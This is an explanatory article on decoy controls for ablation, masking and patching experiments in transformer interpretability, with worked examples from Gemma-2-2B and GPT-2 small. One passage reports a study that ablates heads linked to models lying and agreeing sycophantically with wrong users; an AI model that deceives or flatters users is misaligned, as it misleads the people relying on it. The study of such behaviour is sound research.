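# Decoy controls for ablation, masking and patching experiments in interpretability

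## What ablation, masking and patching experiments claim, and why they need a decoy

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Its main experimental method is intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside the network while it runs and measures the effect on the output. If the output changes, the researcher usually concludes that the altered part causes the behaviour under study. That conclusion can be wrong, because the change may also have pushed the network into a state it never reaches on ordinary inputs. To test for this, the researcher can run a decoy control, applying the same intervention to a matched target that lacks the property in question and checking whether the effect is larger at the real target.

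### How a transformer passes information

Most of these experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs between models: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which describes a tool for teaching interpretability to non-experts. The model gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write as

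x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where x(i, l) is the vector at token i after layer l, and a and m are the outputs of attention and the MLP. This running total is the residual stream. Since everything goes in by addition, whatever one component writes can affect any later component, including those many layers further on.

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. It consists of parallel units called attention heads; GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for such work, has 12 in each of its 12 layers. For each token, a head computes scores for only that token and the earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the residual stream. The MLP works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the residual stream and adds a fixed pattern,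 scaled by that number, to the stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Many experiments report the logit difference, which is the score of one answer minus the score of another.

### Three interventions

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its output and then running the rest of the network as usual. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output or its output on another input, and the choice affects the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the aim as deleting a causal pathway. The method is simple enough to apply to every attention head in turn, which takes L × H evaluations in a model with L layers of H heads. Michel and colleagues did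 this in 2019 for the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little.

Attention masking blocks a route between tokens but leaves the components in place. Geva and colleagues, who call it attention knockout, set the attention score for a chosen pair of tokens to minus infinity. This makes the attention weight zero, so no information passes directly from the earlier token to the later one. The weight that pair would have had goes to the remaining tokens. The researchers gave GPT-2 and GPT-J phrases such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked attention from the last token to the subject, "Beats Music", over several neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They concluded that critical information about the subject passes directly to the last token in those layers.

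In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a source prompt, saves its internal states, then runs it on a target prompt with one saved state pasted in at the matching place. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes the target prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they paste in the layer-20 state saved at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the completion becomes "Paris".

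Patching lets the researcher control which information changes. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a state in the Colosseum prompt holds the facts that the sentence is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation may disturb all of them. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and a patch from an Italian translation changes only the language. To test whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, the researcher copies it from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the state is necessary.

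### What an effect can contain

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the usual reasoning for attention heads, in which researchers remove a head, measure the change in performance, and infer that the head was necessary. Researchers reason similarly about masking and patching, attributing the measured effect to losing or supplying one piece of information.

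*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the effect of an ablation into "deletion", the loss of the information the component carried about the input, and "spoofing", the harm done when the replacement value misleads later layers. The replacement may make the input look like a different input, or it may clash with the rest of the residual stream and produce an off-distribution state, unlike any the network met in training. The later layers were trained on ordinary states, and nothing in training gave them a sensible response to other ones.

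Their measurements suggest that spoofing, the second ingredient, can be the larger. Using GPT-2 small and sentences in which one named person gives something to another, they searched for the constant output that did the least harm for each head and MLP block. Neither zero nor the best constant holds any information about the particular sentence, so any extra harm from zero must come from spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the harm that zero did. Even that share may include some spoofing, since every available constant may disrupt the later layers a little.

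Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching, which copies in a real state, tends to take a model less far off-distribution than zero or mean ablation does. Patching can still produce a state outside the ordinary range, particularly when the researcher copies only part of a state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the ordinary states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, with two of them on its edge at (r, 0) and (0, r). A patch that combines the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also examined three common methods in real models and found that all three produced states measurably outside the ordinary range. They stress that this is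 sometimes harmless, for instance when later layers ignore the directions in which the state has moved.

If the intervention itself disrupts the network, the experiment can appear to confirm a false hypothesis. Suppose a head carries no information about the task, but the network is fragile at the point where that head writes. Overwriting the head lowers the score. The researcher expected this drop if the head performed the task's computation, and so counts it as support, although the fragility alone would have produced the same drop. A result that is about equally likely under both hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either. Patching can mislead in a similar way, because the patched-in state may produce the predicted answer by activating a dormant pathway, one that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

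### The decoy contrast

A decoy separates the two ingredients by supplying the disturbance without the property. For any target t, let

E(t) = clean score − score after intervening on t

and report

contrast = E(target) − average E over the decoys.

The clean score cancels out, so the contrast equals the average score under the decoys minus the score under the real intervention. Kousar and Zia (2026) compute it this way in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a study of an image-recognition network, and call it the content effect. In a patching experiment, the score can be the logit of the target prompt's answer minus the logit of the source prompt's answer, since a successful patch also lowers that score.

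Because decoys differ in their effects, the researcher should report where E(target) falls among the individual decoys as well as the decoy average. If k of K randomly drawn decoys do at least as much damage as the target, a common summary is p = (k + 1)/(K + 1). *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applies this formula to 1,000 random draws of heads.

In an invented example, a model answers 90% of questions about capital cities correctly, and a researcher believes that five particular heads recall the capitals. Zeroing them lowers accuracy to 52%, so E(target) is 38 points, which would look like a strong result without decoys. The researcher then zeroes nine other sets of five heads from the same layers and finds drops of 29, 31, 33, 34, 35, 36, 39, 41 and 46 points. These average 36, so the contrast is only 2 points. Three of the nine decoys reduced accuracy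 more than the real set did, and p is 0.4, which suggests that zeroing almost any five heads from those layers would have produced a similar drop.

Removing a second set of heads lowers the score by only 6 points, but removing any of nine decoys changes it by at most 1 point in either direction, and by zero on average. The raw effect is less than a sixth of the first set's, yet the evidence is considerably better. With only nine decoys, though, p cannot fall below 0.1, however extreme the target's effect.

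A part can matter even when the contrast is near zero. The decoys may carry the same information as the target, or other heads may compensate when one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) therefore allows a failed comparison to support only the verdict "not established", and only for that intervention at that location.

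### What a decoy can match

"Decoy" is not a settled term, and the name matters less than what the comparison holds equal. Most authors write "matched control" or "baseline", and Kousar and Zia write "null". *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) uses "sham", the word for a fake operation in medical trials. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) uses "placebo" for a whole model given extra training on correct medical advice, as a comparison for one trained on harmful advice.

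The easiest property to match between a decoy and the real ablation is the number of components. Removing any components reduces a network's capacity, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each circuit, a set of components that supposedly performs a task, with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Matching the number alone is often not enough, because removing some layers can do more damage than removing others. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), random removals of six layers gave widely varying results because some included critical early layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) withdraws one of its claims after a properly matched comparison. It had originally claimed that ablating a concept at one chosen kind of layer suppressed it substantially more than ablating it at a comparable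 depth, but the real ablation covered several layers, on average 64% of the way through the network, while the decoy covered a single layer at about 36%.

Heads also differ in how strongly they ordinarily write to the residual stream. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses the size of a head's output weights as a stand-in for this. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing heads that supposedly serve both lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) shifted the logit difference by 3.91. Zeroing the same number of random heads shifted it by 0.22, and zeroing heads matched in output weights shifted it by 0.61, so the claim holds against either decoy. In Mistral-7B the three shifts were 0.45, 0.01 and 0.31. Nearly the whole effect remains after subtracting the random-head shift, but only about a third remains after subtracting the weight-matched one.

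A size-matched decoy makes a change of the same magnitude as the real one instead of using other components. Kousar and Zia take the exact change that an ablation makes to the residual stream and shuffle its entries, which keeps its magnitude and point of entry but breaks its relation to what the block computed. For patching, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses random disturbances of equal magnitude. It also checks the procedure by replacing a state with itself, which should change nothing. Researchers need to measure whether the edits are equal in size, because Eftekharizadeh found that two directions scaled to the same length can still produce edits of different sizes when applied to real states.

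The closest match is in content, where the decoy has the same kind, length and position as the real target and lacks only the information at issue. *Characterize Then Distill* blocked chosen heads from reading the tokens that held the evidence for an answer, then blocked the same heads from reading equally many other tokens. For the main pair of heads, the difference was −0.023 (interval −0.091 to +0.045), so no selective effect appeared. Eftekharizadeh's strongest case shows why this kind of match matters. A direction fitted to a misleading hint in the prompt had a larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect.

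Some claims hold up when tested with decoys. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B rhymed with a new word in up to 96% of trials after a patch replaced the state at the original rhyme word with the state for the new one. Patching in an all-zero vector or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather gave rates near zero. This is strong evidence that the result did not come from a generic disturbance, which can spoil many answers but seldom produces one particular rhyme. A state from a third rhyme word would have been a closer match in content than the one from the weather sentence.

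### Four strengths of claim

A raw effect supports only the weakest claim, that the part matters, meaning that intervening on it in this way changes the output on these prompts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention that makes a model refuse requests does not show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism.

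To show that the part matters more than decoys do, one has to compare its effect with theirs. Showing that it matters specifically for the task takes a further comparison, because a part can have a larger effect than every random decoy and still serve all tasks equally. The direct way to measure specificity is to ablate the part and compare the damage on the task studied with the damage on other tasks. Li and Subramani instead keep the task fixed and subtract the average drop in performance caused by ablating other tasks' circuits from the drop caused by ablating that task's own circuit.

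Across six tasks and five models, circuits of heads and MLP blocks beat random sets of the same size on most tasks. But the gap between a task's own circuit and other tasks' circuits was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

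The strongest claim is that the part performs the stated computation. Huang ranks this "mechanistic role" above a specific causal contribution and says that showing it would take additional evidence, such as patching or an analysis of how the heads respond to different inputs. In the invented example, even if removing the capital-city heads harmed only questions about capitals, the heads might just recognise that a question asks for a capital, while other components recall the answer. For evidence that the heads recall it, a researcher could patch their state from a question about France into one about Italy and check whether the model answers "Paris". Patching in their state from a question about Spain should then produce "Madrid".

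## Zero, mean and resample ablation: a head whose effect disappeared

In May 2026, an independent researcher looked for the attention head that drives a particular signal in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Zeroing one head's output cut the signal by 57%, while replacing that output with its average raised the signal by 7%. Both tests used the same model, prompts and head, so only the replacement value differed.

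The signal was a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's internal states. It represents each state as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a feature, and its activation is how strongly it enters the sum at a given token. Researchers hope that single features will correspond to things a person can name, which the individual numbers in the residual stream seldom do. This autoencoder represented the residual stream after layer 12, a vector of 2,304 numbers, using 100 of its 16,384 features at a time.

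The researcher wanted a feature involved in induction, the tendency of language models to predict B after "A B ... A". They built 2,000 prompts, each with a random opening, a pair of tokens, a short gap and the first token of the pair again. They scored every feature by its average activation on these prompts minus its average on matched controls. The top-scoring feature responded to the second occurrence of a word in a short stretch of text, such as "Never stop. Never break." It did not respond to exam questions preceded by worked examples, so it seems to track copying in particular.

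The researcher then ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time and recorded the change in the feature's activation:

| Head in layer 12 | Output set to zero | Output set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

With zero ablation, head 3 stood out clearly, and its confidence interval did not overlap with head 6's. The researcher had half-drafted a write-up presenting head 3 as the driver of the feature before trying mean ablation. With mean ablation, no head changed the feature by more than about 14%, and head 3 moved it in the wrong direction.

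Decoy heads would not have caught this. Zeroing heads 0, 2 and 6 lowered the feature by about 10% on average, about 47 points less than zeroing head 3 did. Comparing heads corrects only for the damage that zeroing does to heads in general. If zeroing does unusually large damage at one head, perhaps because that head's average output is large, the difference stays high and the false claim passes the control.

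Some results did not depend on the replacement value. A second feature, which responds to tokens inside parallel or repeated phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods when the researcher ablated head 6. Head 6 also affected the model's accuracy on the induction prompts more than any other head did.

The researcher did run one decoy control, but for a different claim. Removing the 50 features with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, from a baseline of about 58%, while removing 50 random features lowered it by less than one point. Two more autoencoders, trained from different random starting points, gave drops of 18.8 and 12.2 points. This is good evidence that the features matter as a group, although the effect is spread across many of them, with the top five accounting for only 2.6 of the 10.1 points. The control doesn't show which head drives any of the features.

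The experiment covered one model and one layer, with artificial prompts, and the researcher warns against relying on the exact effect sizes. They did not try resample ablation. They note that the small effects under mean ablation have at least two possible explanations. Many heads may each contribute a little, or several heads may each be sufficient alone. They gave the first explanation a probability of about 60%.

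### Five replacement values

Let a(x) be a component's output on input x, and let D be a set of inputs chosen by the researcher. The main options are:

| Method | Value that replaces a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of a(x′) over all x′ in D |
| Gaussian-noise ablation | a(x + ε), where ε is random noise drawn from N(0, σ²) |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), for one x′ drawn at random from D |
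| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that does the least harm on D |

The first four formulas come from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how language models compensate for damage. Li and Janson proposed the fifth. They define it as

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over D of L(M(x; a), M(x))

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; a) is its output with the component held at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are.

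In noise ablation, unlike the other four, the replacement still depends on x. The researcher adds noise to the vectors that represent the input and uses the component's resulting output, which may retain some of the original information. *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research's 2022 proposal for testing interpretability hypotheses, also objects to patching with noise because the noise takes the model off-distribution and may have no effect if the activations are much larger.

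Mean and resample ablation depend heavily on the choice of D. Miller and colleagues point out that both methods delete information that varies across D and preserve information that is constant. If every prompt in D is in English, the component's average output still encodes that the text is English.

This complicates the Gemma result, because the researcher averaged head 3's output over the induction prompts, all of which end in a repeated token. If head 3 writes a signal that marks the current token as a repeat, that signal would be present at the end of every prompt, and the average could contain part of it. How much would depend on whether the researcher averaged over all positions together or over each position separately. Mean ablation might then leave the feature active even if head 3 drives it. Averaging over ordinary text or the matched control prompts would be a better test. The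 mean-ablation result removes the evidence for the claim about head 3 but doesn't show that the claim is false.

### How zeroing can create an effect

A toy network shows how a component that carries no useful information can appear important. Suppose a component's output, a, is 4, 5 or 6, independently of the right answer. A later unit subtracts max(0, 3 − a) from the correct answer's score. On ordinary inputs a is at least 4, so 3 − a is negative and the unit subtracts nothing.

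If a researcher sets *a* to 0, the unit subtracts 3, so the component seems to contribute three points to the correct answer. If the researcher instead uses the mean, which is 5, the score does not change. It also does not change with a resampled value, because that can only be 4, 5 or 6.

The network does, however, need this component's output to stay at 3 or above, and zeroing correctly reveals that dependence. This does not show that the component supplies information about the answer. Zeroing removes both the constant part of a component's output and the part that varies with the input, whereas mean and resample ablation test only whether the network uses the variation.

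Something similar may have happened in Gemma. The researcher's explanation is that the rest of the network reacts unpredictably to an output of exactly zero, which no head ever produced in training. A simpler mechanism may also explain the result. An autoencoder computes each feature from a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. If head 3's average output raises that sum, removing that output would lower the feature by a similar amount on every prompt where the feature is active, even if the output had no connection with repetition.

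Miller and colleagues describe a transformer whose weights were compiled directly from a short program, so the correct answer is known. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the positions of the tokens. These are the same for every input, so resampling replaces them with identical values and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zeroing removes them and makes it look essential.

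This had already caused confusion when earlier researchers tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model. The methods used resampling, but the researchers scored them against the circuit that zeroing requires, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections instead of whole components, then scored all three against the circuit that resampling requires, which they all recovered perfectly.

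They conclude that the correct circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher has also specified the ablation. Their example is a task in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence with one of two names. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all, and mean ablation to study only how it predicts one name over the other.

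### Averaging activations and averaging effects

A component's mean output is not always a value the network ordinarily receives, although the Gemma researcher describes the mean as in-distribution. Suppose the component in the toy network instead outputs −5 or 5 equally often, and the later unit subtracts max(0, 3 − |a|). On ordinary inputs |a| is 5, so the unit subtracts nothing. The mean is 0, which the component never outputs, so under mean ablation the unit subtracts 3 points, exactly as it does under zero ablation. Under resample ablation it still subtracts nothing.

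McGrath and colleagues state the general difference. Mean ablation averages the activations and then measures one effect. Resample ablation measures the effect of each activation and then averages the effects. If f(a) is the score when the component outputs a, the two methods compute

mean ablation: f(average of a)

resample ablation: average of f(a)

These are equal if f is linear. In the second toy, f has a dip around zero, so they differ by 3 points. Li and Janson add that the mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear and the researcher measures squared error. Real networks are highly nonlinear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

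Mean ablation can also hide a component's importance. Suppose a network contains a spare component that takes over only when the main one outputs zero, and the main one's average output is zero. Then zero and mean ablation both switch on the spare, and the main component looks irrelevant. Resample ablation leaves the spare off, so performance falls.

McGrath and colleagues regard resampling as probably the most principled of their four options, because every replacement is a value that the component really produces. Researchers can also choose D to hold some property of the input fixed. However, the results are noisy. In their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter language model, McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, this reduced the ablated layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer to about zero, but results varied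 widely between replacements. If an experiment resamples only once or twice per prompt, its results may therefore depend more on the particular replacements than on the component.

Mean and resample ablation can give different scores for the same circuit. "Interpretability in the Wild" reported that GPT-2's circuit for choosing between two names reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated. Miller and colleagues found that resampling gave systematically lower scores. The mean-ablation score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Some combinations of replacement value, token positions and component type gave scores above 100% or below zero.

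### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research built a complete testing method on resampling, starting from what researchers mean when they call a module unimportant. They probably mean that the module's activations carry none of the information about the current input that the task requires, though the network may still need those activations to have their usual range and pattern. They can't mean that the network ignores the activations entirely, because replacing them with enormous numbers would wreck almost any model. Resampling tests the more plausible claim directly, since it keeps the usual range and pattern and breaks only the link to the input.

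To use causal scrubbing, a researcher first writes the hypothesis as a diagram of which parts compute what. In Redwood's example, the input includes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B computes whether the second is, part D computes whether either is, and part C doesn't matter.

The diagram then determines which activations the researcher may exchange. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). The first number is greater than 3 in both, so if the hypothesis is right, copying A's activation from one run to the other should make no difference. B's activation can't be exchanged between these runs, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's replacement can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards through the network from the output, making as many random exchanges as the hypothesis allows. If performance falls, the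 hypothesis leaves out something that matters.

The Redwood team tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The intact model had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the correct answers raised this to 4.30. The team scored each hypothesis by the share of that gap the scrubbed model still closed. Their first hypothesis was that three heads pass on all the important information, with two checking that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal and the third checking that no parenthesis closes before it opens. This scored 88%. When they added that the first two heads also check whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis, the score rose to 93%.

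From the 88% result alone, the team would have had little reason to suspect a missing check. Strings that pass one test usually pass the other, so exchanges that ignore the difference barely lower the score. A high score is therefore weak evidence against a close rival of the hypothesis.

Another of their experiments includes something close to a content-matched decoy. The hypothesis was that two later heads depend on an earlier head's output only through one property of the string. When the team replaced that output with the same head's output on other strings that shared the property, the scrubbed model scored 88%. When they used random strings instead, it scored 84%. The four-point difference supports the hypothesis, but the 88% alone would have made the support look much stronger than it was.

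Their most detailed hypothesis scored 72%, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a model that ignored the input and always gave that probability would have had a lower loss, about 0.57. The scrubbed model could do worse because it remained confident even when an exchange made its answer wrong.

### Misleading replacements and optimal ablation

Li and Janson use a minimal example to show why resampling does more than delete information. Suppose a classifier sees only two inputs, x and x′, which have different correct labels. It relies entirely on one component and always gives the correct label a probability of 1. Without that component's information, a sensible prediction would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. But if a researcher copies the component's output on x′ into the run on x, the classifier gives the wrong label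 a probability of 1, and its loss is infinite. The copied value does harm because it carries false information about the input, even though the network routinely produces that value and it is not off-distribution in the usual sense.

Optimal ablation is meant to measure only the harm from deleting a component's information. It estimates how well the model could have performed without that information, with everything else unchanged. The replacement must therefore be independent of the input, as zero, the mean and a randomly resampled value all are. The expected loss under any such method is an average of the losses from different constants, weighted by how often the method uses each one. An average can't be lower than its smallest member, so the best single constant, which optimal ablation uses, does at least as well as any of the other methods. Any extra harm they do is spoofing, which means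 misleading the later layers.

There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. Their 2024 experiments on GPT-2 small used indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They also used a replacement designed for this task, the component's output on the same sentence with random new names. They call this counterfactual ablation and treat it as the best existing way to isolate deletion when a researcher can construct suitable sentences.

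| Replacement | Harm from the best constant as a share of this method's harm (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, mean ablation did about three times as much harm as replacing the output with the best constant, and resample ablation did five to six times as much. Resampling did more harm than the mean even though it uses only natural values, probably because it brings in names from another sentence. The second column matters more to a researcher who only wants to know which components are most important. By that standard, mean and resample ablation are equally good, and zero ablation is clearly worse.

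The replacement also affects judgements about whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the circuit of a given size that best reproduced the model's output when they ablated everything else. Under the other methods, optimised circuits with fewer connections than the hand-made circuit had 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had only 29% less. On a second task, completing a range of years with a later year, the figures were 70–84% and 42%. The hand-made circuits therefore seem fairly good for their size under optimal ablation, although the older methods suggest that they leave out a great deal.

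Optimal ablation gives the lowest measured harm by construction, so a low figure isn't evidence that the method has measured the right thing. The search can also choose a value that the component never outputs. In the first toy network, a constant of 50 does as well as a constant of 5. The method also can't detect that a network relies on the constant part of an output, because it can supply whatever constant works.

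The best constant for one component can change when the researcher ablates others at the same time, so recomputing it for each circuit is impractical in methods that test thousands of candidates one by one.

### When zero does no worse

Zeroing sometimes does less damage than mean ablation. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed growing numbers of units from image-recognition networks and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. They compared the two methods in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Zeroing did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their other experiments.

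They don't explain this result, but the design of the networks suggests a reason. Each unit passed its output through a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so zero was probably a common output, and the mean may have been much rarer. For example, a unit that outputs 0 on three images out of four and 8 on the other has a mean of 2, which it never outputs. An attention head, by contrast, outputs a vector whose entries are almost never all zero. The sensible default replacement value may therefore depend on the type of component, and a researcher can check which values a component normally outputs.

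*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) appears to offer more recent support for zeroing. Roll, Kries and colleagues zeroed parts of five language models with about a billion parameters each and classified the resulting language errors using symptoms from human aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They report that attention and MLP damage produce different patterns of symptoms, and that replacing the removed values with their mean gives qualitatively similar results.

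We can learn little from this about mean ablation of a head, because Roll and colleagues replaced weights, not activations. A layer whose weights all equal their mean still produces an output that depends on the input. Replacing the weights with their overall mean was also almost the same as setting them to zero, because the replacement values had only 0.2% of the magnitude of the weights they replaced.

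They also tried the mean of each row and each column of the weight matrix, which lie slightly further from zero. For each replacement, they measured how similar the difference between attention and MLP damage was to the difference under zeroing, with a score of 1 meaning that the two point in exactly the same direction. The overall mean scored 0.81, but the row and column means scored only 0.38 and 0.40. This check covered one model and used simple measurements of the generated text instead of the aphasia symptoms. If anything, it suggests that the result depends on the replacement.

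Li and Subramani provide better evidence. Their main experiments on circuit specificity used zeroing, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. One reason may be that they compare circuits with other circuits or with random sets, all ablated in the same way, so any damage that zeroing does equally to everything cancels out when they subtract one drop from another. The damage cancels only if it is about equal, which it was not among the heads in Gemma's layer 12.

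## Single heads in GPT-2 compared with random and layer-matched heads

Zeroing does more damage at some heads than at others, so a few decoy heads are a poor guide to the effect of zeroing an arbitrary head. In October 2026, Juli Huang of Stanford compared five heads in GPT-2 small with 1,000 random sets of five and with another 1,000 sets from the same layers. The five heads had a clearly larger effect on a copying task than either kind of decoy. But they also affected an unrelated task, and the gap between their effects on the two tasks was not reliably larger than for a random set. Huang also found a coding error that would have selected five entirely different heads.

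Each copying prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, as in "apple river chair stone. apple river chair", where the correct next word is "stone". This is a small case of induction. Huang generated 200 such prompts and measured a head's effect as the drop in the correct answer's log-probability, in nats (natural-log units), when that head was zeroed. A drop of 0.1 nats means the answer's probability falls to about 90% of its previous value.

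Huang split the 200 prompts in half before measuring any head, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and tested them on the other. The fresh prompts were needed because, even if no head had any real effect, the top 5 of 144 would look better than average by luck on the prompts used to choose them. Luck played little part in this selection, since the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974.

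The comparison task was arithmetic, with 200 prompts such as "Q: 7+12=" and both numbers between 1 and 20. Huang did not use this task to choose heads.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers per token. The layer joins these into one list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, before adding the result to the residual stream. Leaving out a constant term, the result is

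y = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + ... + z₁₂W₁₂

where z_h is the output of head h and W_h is the block of the matrix that acts on it. To remove head h, a researcher sets z_h to zero before the multiplication, which deletes one term and leaves the other eleven alone. It makes no difference whether "the head's output" means z_h or z_hW_h, as *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out, because if z_h is zero, so is the product.

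The code that Huang was checking instead zeroed 64 of the 768 entries of y after the layer had computed it. Every entry of y is a sum over all 12 heads, so this faulty method removes a small slice of every head's contribution and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place.

Suppose a layer has two heads and y has two entries. Head A contributes (3, −1) and head B contributes (−2, 4), so y is (1, 3). Removing head A leaves (−2, 4). Zeroing the first entry of y leaves (0, 3), which still includes A's −1 but has lost B's −2.

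On the copying task, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057 across the 144 heads, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. The correlation is more informative than the lack of overlap, because two unrelated rankings would share none of their top five about 84% of the time.

The mistake is easy to make because the standard software returns the attention layer's finished output, and a 64-entry slice of it looks like one head. Decoys would probably not expose the mistake. If some slices of the residual stream matter more than others, zeroing the five most important slices will have a larger effect than zeroing random ones, even on new prompts, and the researcher will credit five heads that had little to do with the result. Huang instead wrote automatic tests that confirm, before each experiment, that the code zeroes the requested head's numbers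 and no others.

### Why accuracy can hide an effect

GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and none of the arithmetic prompts. Removing parts of the model therefore can't lower its arithmetic accuracy. It can lower copying accuracy, but only if it makes another word more probable than the correct one. If the probability of the correct word, "stone", drops from 44% to 29% while no other word exceeds 10%, accuracy stays the same.

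Log-probability changes in both situations. The correct answer's log-probability averaged −0.83 nats for copying (equivalent to a probability of about 44%) and −7.44 nats for arithmetic (about 0.06%).

A floor effect is especially misleading on a comparison task. If accuracy had been the measure, any head that harmed copying would have appeared perfectly specific to copying, because arithmetic accuracy would have stayed at 0% throughout.

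Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, measured accuracy close to such a floor. Xu zeroed five first-layer heads of OLMo 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 2,000 induction prompts. Accuracy fell from 1.0% to 0.25%, a difference of only 15 prompts, while the correct token's logit fell from 2.56 to 0.99. The accuracy drop was 2.0 standard deviations larger than the average for five decoy sets of random heads from the same layer, and the logit drop was 2.7 standard deviations larger.

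Heimersheim and Nanda likewise recommend continuous measures for exploratory work, where a researcher wants to credit components that contribute only partly to the right answer. They think accuracy can suit a final confirmation, since researchers sometimes care about whether the model gets the answer right.

### Two sets of decoys

The five chosen heads in GPT-2 are heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0 (the first layer), head 3 of layer 1 and head 0 of layer 11 (the last). For the random decoys, Huang drew five heads at a time from all 144. For the layer-matched decoys, each draw took three other heads from layer 0 and one other head from each of layers 1 and 11. Layer matching controls for the possibility that almost any head in layer 0 matters, since every later layer depends on layer 0.

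On the held-out prompts, the chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.353 to 0.474. The random decoys averaged 0.029 and the layer-matched ones 0.051. In each group, 95% of the draws were below about 0.11. None of the 2,000 draws matched the chosen heads, so for each group

p = (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.001

which is the smallest value that 1,000 draws allow. The added 1 counts the real set as one more possible draw, so that p is never exactly zero. Counting draws also avoids a weakness of standard deviations, which are unreliable when there are few decoys. In one of Xu's tests the target came out 36 standard deviations above the average, largely because the five decoys happened to lie close together.

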